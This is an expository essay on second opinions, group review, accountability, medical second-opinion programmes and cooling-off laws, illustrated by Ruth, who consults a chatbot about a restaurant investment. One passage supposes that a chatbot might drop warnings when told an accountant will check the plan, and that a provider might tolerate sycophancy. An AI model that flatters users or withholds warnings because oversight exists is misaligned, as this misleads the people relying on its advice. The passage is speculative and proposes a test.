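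The Delphi method keeps some of the benefits of both independence and discussion. People first give their answers and reasons separately, a moderator circulates them anonymously, and everyone may then revise their answers. Gürçay and colleagues cite a review by Rowe and Wright in which the method beat ordinary discussion in five studies and tied with it in two. Ruth's sister and the accountant could each write down a view before they spoke to each other or to Ruth. Anonymity would be pointless, though, because Ruth would know that any comments on depreciation came from the accountant.

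### Facts that only one person knows

Discussion should be most useful when each person knows something the others don't, but a group can overlook these facts even when together they would change the decision. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two candidates, A and B.

| | Points all three judges know | Extra points each judge alone knows | Total each judge sees | Total the group has |
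|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour of A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Against A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| In favour of B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Against B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

If all the points matter equally, A is clearly better, with six points in favour and three against. But each judge sees only two of the points in favour of A and all three against, while seeing three points in favour of B and two against. All three judges will therefore prefer B and vote for it unanimously. They can find out that A is better only by pooling what they know.

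Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, found that groups often fail to pool information that only some members have. Students read about candidates for student president and then chose one in groups of four. When each member had only part of the information, groups tended to choose the candidate most members had preferred at the start, even though together they knew enough to see that another was better. Members mostly discussed facts that everyone already had and facts that supported their existing preferences.

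In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information. If this refers to odds, as such comparisons often do in meta-analyses, a group that would succeed 80% of the time with full information would succeed about 33% of the time with a hidden profile. Larger groups spent a greater share of their discussion on what everyone already knew, so adding people may not solve the problem.

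People may choose wrongly even when a group shares all its facts. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) found that most people who started with misleading information failed to identify the right option, even when they worked alone and had all the facts. They judged new facts by whether those facts supported the option they already preferred. This is a serious problem for a reviewer who arrives after the decision-maker has made up their mind.

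The candidates in these experiments were invented and nobody had strong feelings about them, but Ruth's decision has much the same structure. Suppose she sends the chatbot's summary to her sister, her husband and the accountant. All of them now know its three points in favour. Her sister may also know that Colin's last business failed, her husband that they will need the money for a new roof, and the accountant that the lease is short. If they meet to discuss the summary, they may never mention these facts.

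Hidden profiles are therefore another reason to ask reviewers what they know before showing them the summary. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues tested a different remedy, an advocacy procedure that structures the discussion. Compared with groups that had unstructured discussions, groups that used the procedure brought up more of the facts that only one person knew, but also more of the facts that everyone knew.

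### Assigned critics and real dissenters

An organisation can make sure that somebody objects to a proposal by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against it whatever he or she thinks. In *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, Schwenk (1990) combined the results of laboratory experiments and found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate had criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone.

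Sincere dissent may work even better than an assigned devil's advocate. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) studied groups in which one member either sincerely disagreed or argued the same position as an assigned role. Sincere dissenters prompted the others to produce more solutions, and more original ones, than devil's advocates did, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate privately held the assigned view. In a related experiment, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more reasons for their original opinion.

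These results are compatible because Schwenk compared assigned criticism with no criticism, while Nemeth compared assigned criticism with sincere criticism. Nemeth also measured how many ideas people had and how original they were, and having more ideas or more original ones does not always lead to a better decision. None of the participants were deciding what to do with their own savings. Someone emotionally committed to a plan may find sincere criticism harder to dismiss than assigned criticism, but may also be more hurt by it and stop listening.

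A more basic problem arises when a reviewer must object to every plan. If Ruth knows that the accountant would have objected even to an excellent investment, she learns nothing about this one from the objection itself. Only its content can help her, for example if it points out that the lease expires in two years, and she may not consider the content if she regards the review as a formality. It would probably be better to ask the reviewer for an honest verdict and the strongest evidence against that verdict. A rule could also let Ruth choose from several reviewers but require at least one who doubts the plan.

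People can get a chatbot to play devil's advocate with almost no effort, and its objections may contain useful facts. But Ruth will know that it is arguing against the restaurant because she asked it to, just as it earlier argued in favour at her request.

### Advisers who know about the second opinion

So far, the first adviser has been assumed to behave the same way whether or not anyone else gives an opinion. Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, tested this assumption in four experiments with advisers who had a financial reason to mislead.

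In the first experiment, each adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and knew that exactly 301 were filled. The adviser sent an estimate to another person, who saw only nine of the dots and would win $5 for getting within 10 of the right number. The adviser earned $5 if that person's answer was too high, or $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Some recipients also heard from a second adviser, who had no conflict of interest but did not know the exact number.

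Of the advisers who knew about the second adviser, 78.7% exaggerated enough to cost the other person the prize, compared with 50.5% of the rest. Those who knew were also more willing to admit that they had put their own earnings first. In the next experiment, advisers who knew that the other person would certainly get a free second opinion rated exaggeration as less unethical. They seem to have felt less responsible for someone who had another source of advice.

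The second opinion still helped. In the first experiment, 48.0% of people with two advisers won the prize, compared with 29.2% of those with one. Among people with two advisers, accuracy was about the same whether or not the first adviser had known about the second.

In the second experiment, advisers exaggerated about as much when the second opinion was optional and cost $2 as when it was free and guaranteed. About 71% of people bought it, and those who trusted the first adviser more were less likely to. An optional safeguard could therefore worsen the advice everyone gets while protecting only those suspicious enough to use it.

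The third experiment varied the quality and price of the optional second opinion. Well-informed second advisers knew the exact number of dots, and poorly informed ones saw the grid for 10 seconds.

| Second adviser | First advisers who exaggerated | People who got the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Well informed, 50 cents | 44.6% | 80.4% |
| Well informed, $3 | 59.6% | 46.2% |
| Poorly informed, 50 cents | 66.7% | 15.7% |
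| Poorly informed, $3 | 75.0% | 8.9% |

Advisers exaggerated least when a cheap expert could expose them. In the fourth experiment, the possibility of repeat business also made them more honest, and knowing about a second adviser no longer increased their bias. A required second opinion should therefore be competent and easy to get, and the first adviser should have something to lose if it shows their advice was bad.

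Counting dots for a gift voucher is very unlike advising a friend, and the advisers never met the people they misled, so the result is more relevant to a salesperson or a broker than to Ruth's sister. It also depends on the adviser knowingly being somewhat less honest for money.

Sah and Loewenstein tested only humans, so it is unknown whether an AI adviser would behave similarly. A chatbot earns no vouchers, but it has learned from human writing, in which advisers often speak more freely when a professional will check the details. If Ruth mentions that an accountant will look at the plan on Thursday, the chatbot might leave out warnings it would otherwise have given, or it could equally become more careful. Researchers could test this easily by sending a model the same plans with and without the sentence about the accountant and comparing the replies.

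The chatbot's provider is a closer match for the conflicted advisers. A company that profits when users enjoy its product might put less effort into reducing sycophancy if the law required someone else to catch the resulting errors. This too is conjecture, but the experiments suggest addressing this by telling the provider, and perhaps the public, how often reviewers find its advice seriously wrong.

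### Expecting to justify a decision

Knowing that she will have to explain herself to a reviewer can also change how Ruth thinks before the review. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under fairly narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, people need to learn that they will have to justify themselves to someone whose views they don't know. That person should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how they reached the decision.

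People tend to shift their views towards what they know their audience wants to hear. An employee who has to justify his decisions to a manager known to like AI recommendations may therefore follow such recommendations more often. Once people have committed themselves to a decision, they tend to look for arguments to defend it.

Ruth's case doesn't meet the timing condition. If she first hears about the review on Wednesday, after three weeks of planning, she will probably spend Thursday preparing her defence. That used to take effort, which might have exposed a gap in the argument, but her chatbot can write a defence in seconds. A rule she had agreed with her bank months earlier would come closer, provided she remembered it when Colin made his offer.

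Lerner and Tetlock also found that accountability mainly reduces errors that come from too little effort or self-criticism. It can make other errors worse, for instance when people give weight to irrelevant details to seem thorough. Accountability is also unlikely to correct the error in the Batista and Griffiths model, because that error does not come from careless thinking.

In much of this research, people make judgements about strangers or invented problems and have little to defend except their consistency. Ruth also has a friendship and three weeks of hopes to defend, so she probably feels a stronger pull to justify herself. A reviewer could try to counter this by asking which facts she had looked for that might have counted against the restaurant, and what she had found. If she had looked for none, a well-written defence would not help her answer.

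## Medical second opinions: a hospital trial and programme records

Hospitals and health insurers have required second opinions since the 1970s, mostly before surgery. These decisions did not involve AI, but they were real, expensive and often impossible to reverse.

### A randomised trial of a mandatory second opinion

The strongest test took place in Latin America, where caesarean rates are among the highest in the world. In *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections*, Althabe, Belizan and colleagues (2004) put 36 hospitals in Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala and Mexico into matched pairs and randomly chose one hospital in each pair to adopt a mandatory second-opinion rule. Thirty-four hospitals, with 149,276 deliveries, completed the trial.

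Under the rule, a doctor who decided on a non-emergency caesarean had to consult a second doctor of equal or higher standing. The second doctor applied a set of guidelines and discussed the case with the first, who then made the final decision. The second doctor knew that the first wanted to operate, so the review was not blind.

The researchers compared caesarean rates in the six months before the rule and the six months after it. Relative to the comparison hospitals, the rate fell by 7.3%, or about 1.9 percentage points from a starting rate of 26%. The researchers had hoped for a 25% fall. *Maternity service organisational interventions that aim to reduce caesarean section* reports that unplanned caesareans fell by 2.2 points, while planned ones did not change significantly.

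Doing fewer caesareans is an improvement only if the ones avoided were unnecessary. London's *Hospitals with Second Opinion Policy Perform Fewer Cesarean Sections* reports that the rule had no significant effect on stillbirths, newborn deaths, admissions to intensive care or maternal deaths. However, only one or two mothers died per 10,000 births, so even a trial of this size could have missed a moderate change in that risk. Women were about equally satisfied with their care in both groups of hospitals. Among those who knew their doctor had consulted a colleague, 90% said this made them feel better.

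### Why the rate fell more than the reviews explain

Doctors obtained a second opinion for 88% of non-emergency caesareans. The second doctor agreed with the first in 96% of cases, and only 2% of decisions changed.

At the starting rate, 1,000 deliveries would include 260 caesareans, and the trial's result implies about 19 fewer. If second opinions had cancelled 2% of the 260, they would account for about 5 of the 19, and something else would have to explain the other 14.

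The usual explanation is the sentinel effect. Suppose a doctor on a night shift is inclined to operate because labour is slow. She knows she will have to find a colleague and justify the operation, and she isn't sure she can. If she waits two more hours and the baby arrives, nobody will record a changed decision, because she never proposed the operation.

The results fit this explanation fairly well, but they fit others too. The hospitals with the rule also received flowcharts for deciding when a caesarean was necessary. Osis and Cecatti (2006), in *Brazilian doctors' perspective on the second opinion strategy before a C-section*, surveyed 72 doctors who had worked under the rule. Half thought it had been effective. Of these, 54% said the written protocol was the most effective part, and 29% named the consultant. Every hospital had received information about good practice before the trial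 began, so information alone probably doesn't explain the difference, but a flowchart that doctors must use at the bedside might.

Another trial suggests that hospitals can reduce caesareans without a mandatory second opinion. *DECIDE* describes an experiment at 22 hospitals in Burkina Faso, where researchers promoted decision rules through training, audits and text-message reminders. The share of caesareans that were unnecessary fell from 19% to 7% in the hospitals that received this help and rose from 18% to 23% in the others. But an audit is a later review, and these doctors may have been anticipating it. Cochrane's *non clinical interventions reducing unnecessary caesarean section* includes guidelines with a second opinion and guidelines with audits among the few approaches that high-quality evidence supports. Because both combine review with guidelines, neither shows what review would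 achieve without them.

The delay may also have helped, since labour continues while a doctor looks for a colleague. The hospitals with the rule started with a higher rate of caesareans during labour (17% compared with 15%), so their rate might have fallen somewhat towards the average anyway.

There may not be much of a gap to explain, because the 95% confidence interval for the overall fall runs from 0.2% to 14.5%, which includes the 2% that changed decisions could account for. Doctors could not have caused the fall by calling more operations emergencies to avoid the rule, because the researchers counted all caesareans.

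The sentinel effect seems the most likely main cause, but the trial cannot separate it from the effect of the flowcharts. If the flowcharts were the main cause, a hospital could hand them out without taking a second doctor away from other patients, but if doctors used them only because a second doctor would check, the hospital still needs that doctor, even though he almost always agrees.

All the hospitals in the Brazilian part of the trial were public, and only 36% of the doctors who had worked under the rule thought it feasible in private hospitals. The most common objection was that private doctors would not accept having their decisions questioned. Some also said that private hospitals had interests other than the best way to deliver a baby. Review may therefore be hardest to introduce in the hospitals where it would help most.

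### What happened when a review ended

If a review works mainly by discouraging weak proposals, abolishing it should have a much larger effect than one would expect from the number of rejections. A report by California's workers' compensation commission, CHSWC (2007), describes such a case in Washington State.

Washington's labour department used to review every request for an MRI scan of an injured worker. It rejected only 2% of them, and the reviews cost twice as much as they saved on scans, so in 1999 the department decided to stop. Spinal scans had been increasing by about 3% a year. In 2000 they rose by 23%, from 9,357 to 11,476, and lower-limb scans rose by 31%. CHSWC estimates that ending the review increased spinal scans by about 19% and lower-limb scans by about 25%. The effect on upper-limb scans was less clear.

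On these estimates, the review had been preventing roughly ten times as many scans as it rejected. The department had judged the review by its rejections, which reflected only a small part of its effect, and abolished it.

This is some of the most direct evidence for a sentinel effect, but it comes from one state with no comparison group, and demand for MRI scans may have been rising for other reasons. CHSWC reports only the number of scans, not whether the extra ones helped injured workers. The department could refuse to authorise a scan, so doctors had a stronger reason to anticipate its decision than they would with an advisory second opinion.

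### The American surgical programmes

The idea of requiring second opinions on a large scale began in New York in 1972, when the physician Eugene McCarthy set up a programme with Cornell and a union benefit fund. In 1974 McCarthy reported that second doctors had failed to confirm 18.7% of recommended operations and that the programme saved $2.63 for every dollar spent. Congress, which was looking for ways to control health costs, took an interest.

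*State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, covers programmes that required second opinions before surgery under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Massachusetts made second opinions compulsory for certain Medicaid operations in 1976. An evaluation published in the early 1980s found that the programme had reduced the number of operations by 20% and saved about $1 million a year. Voluntary programmes saved nothing because few patients took part.

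The Inspector General attributes the difference to the sentinel effect. If second opinions are optional and most patients don't ask for one, a surgeon has little reason to recommend fewer doubtful operations.

Second opinions themselves could hardly have produced a 20% fall. The highest non-confirmation rate any state later reported was 10.6%, in Michigan, where half the patients with an unfavourable second opinion had the operation anyway. At those rates, second opinions would directly prevent only about 5% of operations.

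Some of the rest may have come from patients giving up. CHSWC cites earlier research in which much of the saving came from patients who never went for the required second opinion, and notes that about a third of patients in such programmes did not complete the process. This differs from the sentinel effect because the surgeon still recommends the operation, but the patient drops out. An inconvenient appointment can discourage people who need surgery as easily as people who don't, so a rule that works this way may save money without improving decisions.

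By 1990, 14 states had compulsory programmes. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs* compares their rules. Washington covered two procedures, Colorado and Indiana covered 27, and Oregon covered every planned operation that required a hospital stay. Eleven states restricted business links between the two doctors. But six allowed the second doctor to perform the operation, so that doctor could agree that surgery was necessary and then be paid to do it.

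Eight states reported how often the second doctor disagreed, and the average was 4.9%. The rate was lowest in Oregon, Colorado and Minnesota, where Medicaid would not pay for an operation unless the second doctor confirmed it. In the five states with the highest rates, Medicaid paid either way. Surgeons may have proposed fewer doubtful operations when the second doctor could stop payment, or second doctors may have been more reluctant to disagree when that would prevent the operation. Oregon's rate of 0.59% may also have been low because the state reviewed so many routine cases.

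### Why the programmes declined

In 1983 the Inspector General had urged the government to make second opinions compulsory throughout Medicaid and Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. After reviewing the 14 state programmes, the Inspector General supported dropping the plan for Medicaid. Only three states had recently evaluated their programmes, and the results were inconsistent. In Wisconsin, a 1981 evaluation found savings, a 1985 evaluation found that the programme broke even, and a later one found that it paid for itself for only one of the two procedures examined.

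Michigan ended its programme in 1990. State officials noted that half of the patients whose need for surgery was not confirmed had it anyway. They also thought that doctors had changed their habits and become used to having colleagues review their decisions, and concluded that a second opinion had been appropriate when the programme began but no longer was. The programme may have succeeded so well that Michigan could safely do without it, or Michigan may have been about to repeat Washington's experience with scans. Ending the programme did not test which was true, because Michigan kept another form of review before hospital admission.

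Other reviewers were also unconvinced. The Institute of Medicine's *Impact of Prior Review Programs* (1989) found the evidence that second opinions control costs weaker than the evidence for other kinds of advance review, which was itself imperfect. It noted that a second opinion can also lead to more surgery, by reassuring a reluctant patient that the operation is a good idea. Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) found that every study they reviewed lacked a proper control group, a full measure of costs and outcomes, or enough time and patients to detect changes. They considered the value of the programmes an open question.

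The New York approach continued for union members into the 1990s. *Second Surgical Opinion Programs* (Worner, Chen and colleagues, 1997) examined 5,601 consultations from 1993 and 1994. The second doctor did not confirm 490 of the proposed operations, or 9%, and 62% of those patients had no operation in the following two years. The programme had a cost-benefit ratio of 1.34, which presumably means it saved $1.34 for every dollar spent. McCarthy was one of the researchers, so the evaluation was not external. The researchers also did not report how many patients skipped surgery after a favourable second opinion, so it is hard to say how many operations the unfavourable opinions prevented.

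### A comparison from California

A later programme allowed a somewhat better comparison. In 2003 California passed a law that let employers object when a doctor recommended spinal surgery for an injured worker. The state then randomly chose a surgeon from a list to give a second opinion. The deadlines were so tight that the state rejected more than half of the employers' requests on technical grounds. The workers in those cases formed a rough comparison group, because their employers had also objected but could not compel a second opinion.

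CHSWC surveyed both groups about a year after the original recommendation. Of the workers who went through the compulsory process, 65% had had surgery, compared with 64% of the others. Changes in the condition of their backs were also similar. But only 24% of the first group were back at work, compared with 34% of the second. CHSWC suggests that the compulsory process took longer and so delayed recovery.

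Most of the other workers got a second opinion without being required to, so this was not a comparison between having one and having none. California had introduced other controls on treatment at about the same time. The result suggests that requiring second opinions adds little where people already seek them and insurers already check the treatment. It also shows that a review can impose a cost even when it changes nothing. CHSWC recommended that the state either abolish the process or keep it only for workers appealing a refusal.

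The reports from the programme's first months also raise doubts about the reviewers. About half of the reports recommended against surgery. Some reviewing surgeons seemed to approve nearly every operation and others to oppose nearly every one, although most had written very few reports. If this pattern was real, a worker's result depended partly on which surgeon the state chose.

### Interpreting disagreement

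| Programme | Second opinions against the operation | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Latin American caesareans | 4% | About half of the first doctors changed their decision |
| Medicaid in eight US states | 4.9% on average | In three states, about half of the patients had the operation anyway |
| New York union members | 9% | 38% had the operation within two years |
| Spinal surgery in California | About 50% of early reports | In a later survey, 47% had the operation anyway |

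The programmes' non-confirmation rates differ more than tenfold, but in each programme roughly 40% to 50% of unfavourable second opinions did not stop the operation. If other advisory reviews work the same way, an estimate of their benefit should count only about half of the objections as decisions stopped. Some patients who went ahead may have been right to do so, especially if a third doctor supported the operation.

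The non-confirmation rate alone is little help in judging whether a review is worthwhile. A low rate may mean that the first doctors are good, that they have stopped proposing doubtful operations, or that the second doctors approve whatever they see. A hospital could learn more by adding a few invented cases with known flaws to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. It could also check whether doctors propose fewer operations after the review begins.

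A high disagreement rate is equally ambiguous, particularly when patients choose whether to get a second opinion. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 surgical recommendations are doubtful. Half of the patients who receive them sense a problem and get a second opinion, and 5% of the other 900 patients also get one. If second doctors reject every doubtful recommendation and 5% of the sound ones, they will disagree in 55% of the cases they see. If all 1,000 patients had to get a second opinion, the same doctors would disagree in only 14.5% of cases.

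This is selection bias, and it helps explain why the Institute of Medicine found much higher confirmation rates in compulsory programmes than in voluntary ones. The example also gives some support to voluntary second opinions, since patients who can sense a problem use doctors' time efficiently. But half of the doubtful recommendations go unchecked, and the unchecked share could be larger among people like Ruth, whose chatbot helped her answer her doubts.

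### Second opinions that patients and doctors request

Ferreira, Zadro and colleagues (2022), in *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, reviewed 12 studies of people who were considering back or neck surgery or whose doctors had recommended it. Patients requested the second opinion in six of the studies, doctors in four and insurers in two. Agreement on the need for surgery ranged from 0% to 83%. Agreement on the diagnosis ranged from 53% to 96%, but only two studies measured it.

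None of the 12 studies was a randomised trial, and Ferreira and colleagues rated 11 of them as poor. Second opinions generally favoured less surgery and may have reduced it in the short term, but some patients may only have postponed their operations. Patients also had fewer scans in some programmes, though they may have had more of other treatments, such as injections.

The study with 53% agreement on diagnosis was the only one rated fair. At a private hospital in Brazil, each patient saw two specialists who did not perform spinal surgery. If both opposed an operation, the hospital offered physiotherapy. If they disagreed or both favoured surgery, a board of spine surgeons made the final recommendation. The hospital therefore used the most experts only when an operation was still possible. The first two specialists would not be paid to operate, though such specialists may prefer other treatments.

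Van Such and colleagues (2017) compared the diagnoses of 286 patients before and after primary-care clinicians referred them to the Mayo Clinic, a large American medical centre. The final diagnosis matched the original in 12% of cases, was a more precise version of it in 66%, and was distinctly different in 21%. The last figure is not an error rate for all diagnoses, because clinicians refer patients whose cases puzzle them, and the Mayo doctors saw those patients later, when they could order more tests and more symptoms may have appeared.

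A changed diagnosis or treatment is also not necessarily better. The second opinion may be better if the second doctor has more experience or information, but people may give it extra weight simply because it came last.

Even patients' outcomes may not show whether the second opinions were right. In the California survey, workers who had surgery reported much more improvement in their backs than workers who did not, but they were less likely to be back at work (27% compared with 39%). A reader might therefore conclude that too many surgeons had said no if they judged the second opinions by pain, or too few if they judged them by employment. The two groups of workers may also have differed before any surgery. The caesarean trial avoids most of these problems because the researchers assigned the rule to hospitals at random and measured the health of mothers and babies as well as the number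 of operations.

### Double-checking medicines

Nurses give each other a quicker kind of second opinion many times a day. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check the drug and the dose before the first gives a patient certain medicines, particularly risky ones. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In practice, the first nurse may ask, "That's 5 millilitres, isn't it?", so the second hears the answer before working it out.

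Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines on the wards of a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked only 1% of these independently. In about 93%, the first nurse gave the second information that could have influenced the check. Among these 3,563 doses, those that were double-checked were not significantly less likely to involve an error than those that were not.

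The study shows how easily a busy workplace can satisfy a rule about second opinions without getting an independent judgement, and a record with two signatures looks the same whether or not the second check was independent. It does not show that independent checks fail, since the nurses performed hardly any. The study was also observational, and nurses may have checked difficult doses more carefully.

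An organisation that reviews AI-advised decisions could easily make the same mistake. If an employee sends a colleague the chatbot's recommendation and asks whether it looks all right, the colleague is in much the same position as the second nurse. Nothing hides one nurse's answer from another at the same bedside, but review software could hide the recommendation until the colleague has entered an answer.

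### Whether review would change AI-advised decisions in advance

In medicine, much of the effect of review seems to come from people changing their decisions because they expect a review, before any reviewer gives an opinion. No study appears to have tested whether people who use AI would do the same.

An employee who regularly makes decisions with an AI's help is fairly similar to a doctor in the caesarean trial, since both answer to colleagues they will meet again and can learn what a reviewer is likely to reject. Ruth, by contrast, would face a single review and have no flowchart for restaurant investments. She could look harder at Colin's accounts, or she could ask her chatbot to make the proposal more convincing. If she did the latter, the accountant might approve a bad plan, and the low non-confirmation rate would look the same as a successful sentinel effect. Accountability experiments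 also suggest that she would need to know about the review before she made up her mind.

The surgical programmes also differ from AI advice in how review affects the adviser. In Massachusetts, the surgeon gave the advice and the patient decided whether to follow it, so the sentinel effect changed the adviser's behaviour. Ruth is in the patient's position and the chatbot is in the surgeon's, but the chatbot has no reputation among local accountants to protect and usually has no information that a review is coming.

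An employer could test the effect on its own staff fairly cheaply by telling a randomly chosen half that a colleague will review some of their AI-advised decisions. Assessors who don't know which half each person belongs to would then grade the proposals from both groups. The employer would also need to record the proposals that staff considered and dropped, including the good ones, because a review that discourages bad ideas may also discourage unusual ones.

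## Cooling-off laws and waiting periods

A cooling-off period is easier to write into law than a second opinion because it requires only time, whereas a second opinion requires another person who is competent, available and usually paid. Under a right to cancel, a deal goes ahead unless the buyer acts to stop it. Under a waiting period, it cannot go ahead until the time is up. Most studies of cancellation rights find that few people use them. Most studies of waiting periods are about guns, and several find that the wait saves lives. Part of this contrast comes from the difference between the two devices, and part from researchers counting cancellations in one case and deaths in the other.

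*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) describes the main American rules. Since 1974, the Federal Trade Commission has given people three days to cancel most purchases from door-to-door sellers. A 1968 law gives many borrowers who pledge their home as security three days to cancel, but excludes those borrowing to buy or build the home. European law allows two weeks for most purchases made online, by phone or away from the seller's premises. American lawmakers seem to have chosen three days mostly by intuition.

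The House of Representatives voted for a version of the 1968 law that would have created a waiting period by making lenders disclose their terms at least three days before a deal. Negotiators from the two chambers replaced this with a right to cancel in the three days after the deal, and gave no reason for the change.

### How often people cancel

In 2010, Sovern's assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses that probably had to offer a right to cancel, most of them home-improvement contractors. Only 200 answered questions, and 155 of these gave customers a written notice of the right. About 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% said a tenth or more did.

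Among sellers who gave only the written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers about their right to cancel. The difference may be because people don't read notices, but the sellers chose whether to mention the right, and those who did may have differed in other ways. For example, if they had more customers, they were more likely to have had at least one cancellation. The figures also come from sellers' memories, and the most aggressive sellers may have been the least willing to answer.

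Surveys from 1981 had similar results. In one survey of more than 1,400 American consumers, none had used the Federal Trade Commission's three-day right to cancel a purchase. However, very few were unhappy within the three days, and about 82% received the product only after that period had ended, too late to cancel if it didn't work.

Cancellation rates were much higher in the Australian state of Victoria. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) reports a survey of 1,500 people, weighted to represent the state's adults. About 8% had used a legal right to cancel in the previous two years. Only about 43% had made a purchase that carried such a right, so roughly one in five of those buyers had used it. This figure isn't directly comparable with Sovern's because it counts people rather than contracts, and someone who signed several contracts had several chances to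 cancel.

The type of purchase probably matters too. Of the Victorians who cancelled, 59% had signed up for gas or electricity, often with someone who phoned or came to the door. Cancelling such a contract usually means staying with the existing supplier, while doing nothing means changing, so customers who preferred the familiar had a reason to cancel. One woman rang her existing supplier a few days after signing with a competitor, got a better offer and cancelled the new contract.

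A company that sold courses on becoming wealthy reported the highest rate. It sold them for $3,000 to $6,000 at high-energy seminars. The one time it promoted a refund period, about 70% of buyers asked for their money back, and it now avoids mentioning refunds. This is one representative's account, but it suggests that many people will cancel if they know they can and their enthusiasm has faded.

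### Why unhappy buyers do nothing

Behavioural research suggests several reasons people might keep a purchase they don't want. People tend to value things more once they own them. In one experiment that Sovern describes, researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, and about nine in ten refused to swap, whichever they had received. People also tend to leave existing arrangements alone, and once they have made a decision, they discount evidence that it was wrong. They may also buy something because they can cancel later, and then never cancel.

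Consumer Affairs Victoria asked dissatisfied buyers why they had not cancelled. The most common answer, given by 23%, was that the cooling-off period had already ended. Another 16% hadn't thought of it, 9% said it seemed too hard and 5% felt intimidated by the seller. Only 3% said it was because they didn't know they had the right to cancel, although a third of all buyers had not known this when they bought. Better notices might therefore help less than Sovern's comparison suggests.

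Embarrassment can also strongly deter buyers from cancelling. One couple in Victoria bought an education programme for just over $6,000 after hours of sales pressure, then argued for days about whether to cancel. The wife told the researchers that they kept it largely because they were too embarrassed to admit the mistake. In one of the 1981 surveys, about a quarter of the few dissatisfied buyers who had done nothing said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson.

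*Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* (Harrison, 2016) describes an online experiment that Harrison and Josh Newton ran at Deakin University in Australia to test whether people change their minds when they have the chance. Among the 759 participants, those offered a cooling-off period kept their first choice, even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. Participants faced no salesperson and probably had little money to lose, so real buyers might try harder to cancel, or might find it more awkward.

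Harrison concludes that the law should reverse the default, so that a contract signed at home lapses unless the buyer confirms it. The buyer would have to contact the seller between 24 and 48 hours after signing, and the seller could not contact the buyer in the meantime. An American model law had already proposed a similar rule in 1970, under which a sale away from the seller's premises would not bind buyers until they confirmed it in writing.

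Reversing the default makes inertia stop purchases, including good ones, instead of completing them. In a hypothetical group of 100 people in Ruth's position, each person has $60,000 to lose on a bad investment and $15,000 to gain on a good one. Half of them do nothing after signing, whatever they would prefer, and the other half choose correctly.

| Bad investments out of 100 | Gain from a right to cancel | Gain from requiring confirmation |
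|---|---|---|
| 10 | $300,000 | −$75,000 |
| 20 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| 30 | $900,000 | $1,275,000 |

If 30 investments are bad, the right to cancel stops 15 of them, while requiring confirmation stops all 30 but also 35 good ones. The two rules do equally well when 20 investments are bad, regardless of how many people do nothing. The better default is whichever suits the average person who fails to act. Requiring confirmation therefore makes sense for sales methods that mostly produce purchases people regret, but much less sense for ordinary shopping.

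### What the right does to sellers

A right to cancel could protect even buyers who never use it, if the risk of losing a sale makes sellers behave better. Officials in several American states told the Federal Trade Commission that complaints had dropped sharply after their states introduced such rights. On this view, cancellations are rare because the law has already stopped the worst sales practices.

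Sovern finds this implausible, because dishonest sellers are unlikely to fear something that rarely happens. A rarely used check can still have a large effect if people change their behaviour to avoid it, as doctors seem to have done under Washington State's review of MRI scans. But those doctors had to get every request past a reviewer, whereas a salesperson who loses one sale in 100 may still profit from pressing the other 99 customers. Many sellers had also allowed cancellations before the law required them to. The evidence on complaints is too anecdotal to settle the question.

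A cooling-off right can also make high-pressure selling easier. A salesperson can tell a hesitant customer to sign now because there are ten days to change their mind. A telecommunications company in Victoria found that 20% of its customers cancelled when its sales teams used this line, and 5% after it told them to stop. At those rates, the teams would have needed about 19% more sign-ups with the line to keep as many customers as without it, which may be why the company thought it a bad technique.

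People who sign because they can cancel are harmed only if they then don't cancel. If sellers in Sovern's survey mentioned the right to cancel in order to close sales, that might also explain why they had more cancellations. However, only 31% of those asked thought the right made people more willing to buy, while 58% thought it did not.

Some sellers also try to talk buyers out of cancelling, so buyers who want to use the right may face the same sales pressure again. One introduction agency in Victoria, which matches people with potential partners, said that about three clients a month tried to cancel and that only one in three went through with it after talking to the agency. Another company told a customer that he could not cancel until his documents arrived in the post, although he was about to leave home for four weeks.

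### Waiting before signing

Retirement villages in Victoria allow an unusually direct comparison, because people moving into them had both a waiting period before signing and a right to cancel afterwards. They had to have the documents for at least 21 days before signing, and then had three days to cancel. None of the village operators Consumer Affairs Victoria interviewed could recall anyone cancelling in those three days, and some called the 21 days the real cooling-off period.

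Housebuilders described a similar pattern. Their customers typically spent 12 to 15 weeks on quotations, soil tests and drawings before signing a contract. Between 20% and 25% pulled out during that time, and those who signed hardly ever used their five-day right to cancel.

The researchers interviewed only a few operators and builders. Even if both devices worked equally well, few customers would cancel after a long wait, because most of the doubtful ones would already have withdrawn. The builders' customers also learned what the house would cost and what the ground was like, so time alone may not explain why they withdrew. Still, people seem quite willing to back out before signing. Ruth would probably find it easier to tell Colin that she is still thinking than to ask for her money back.

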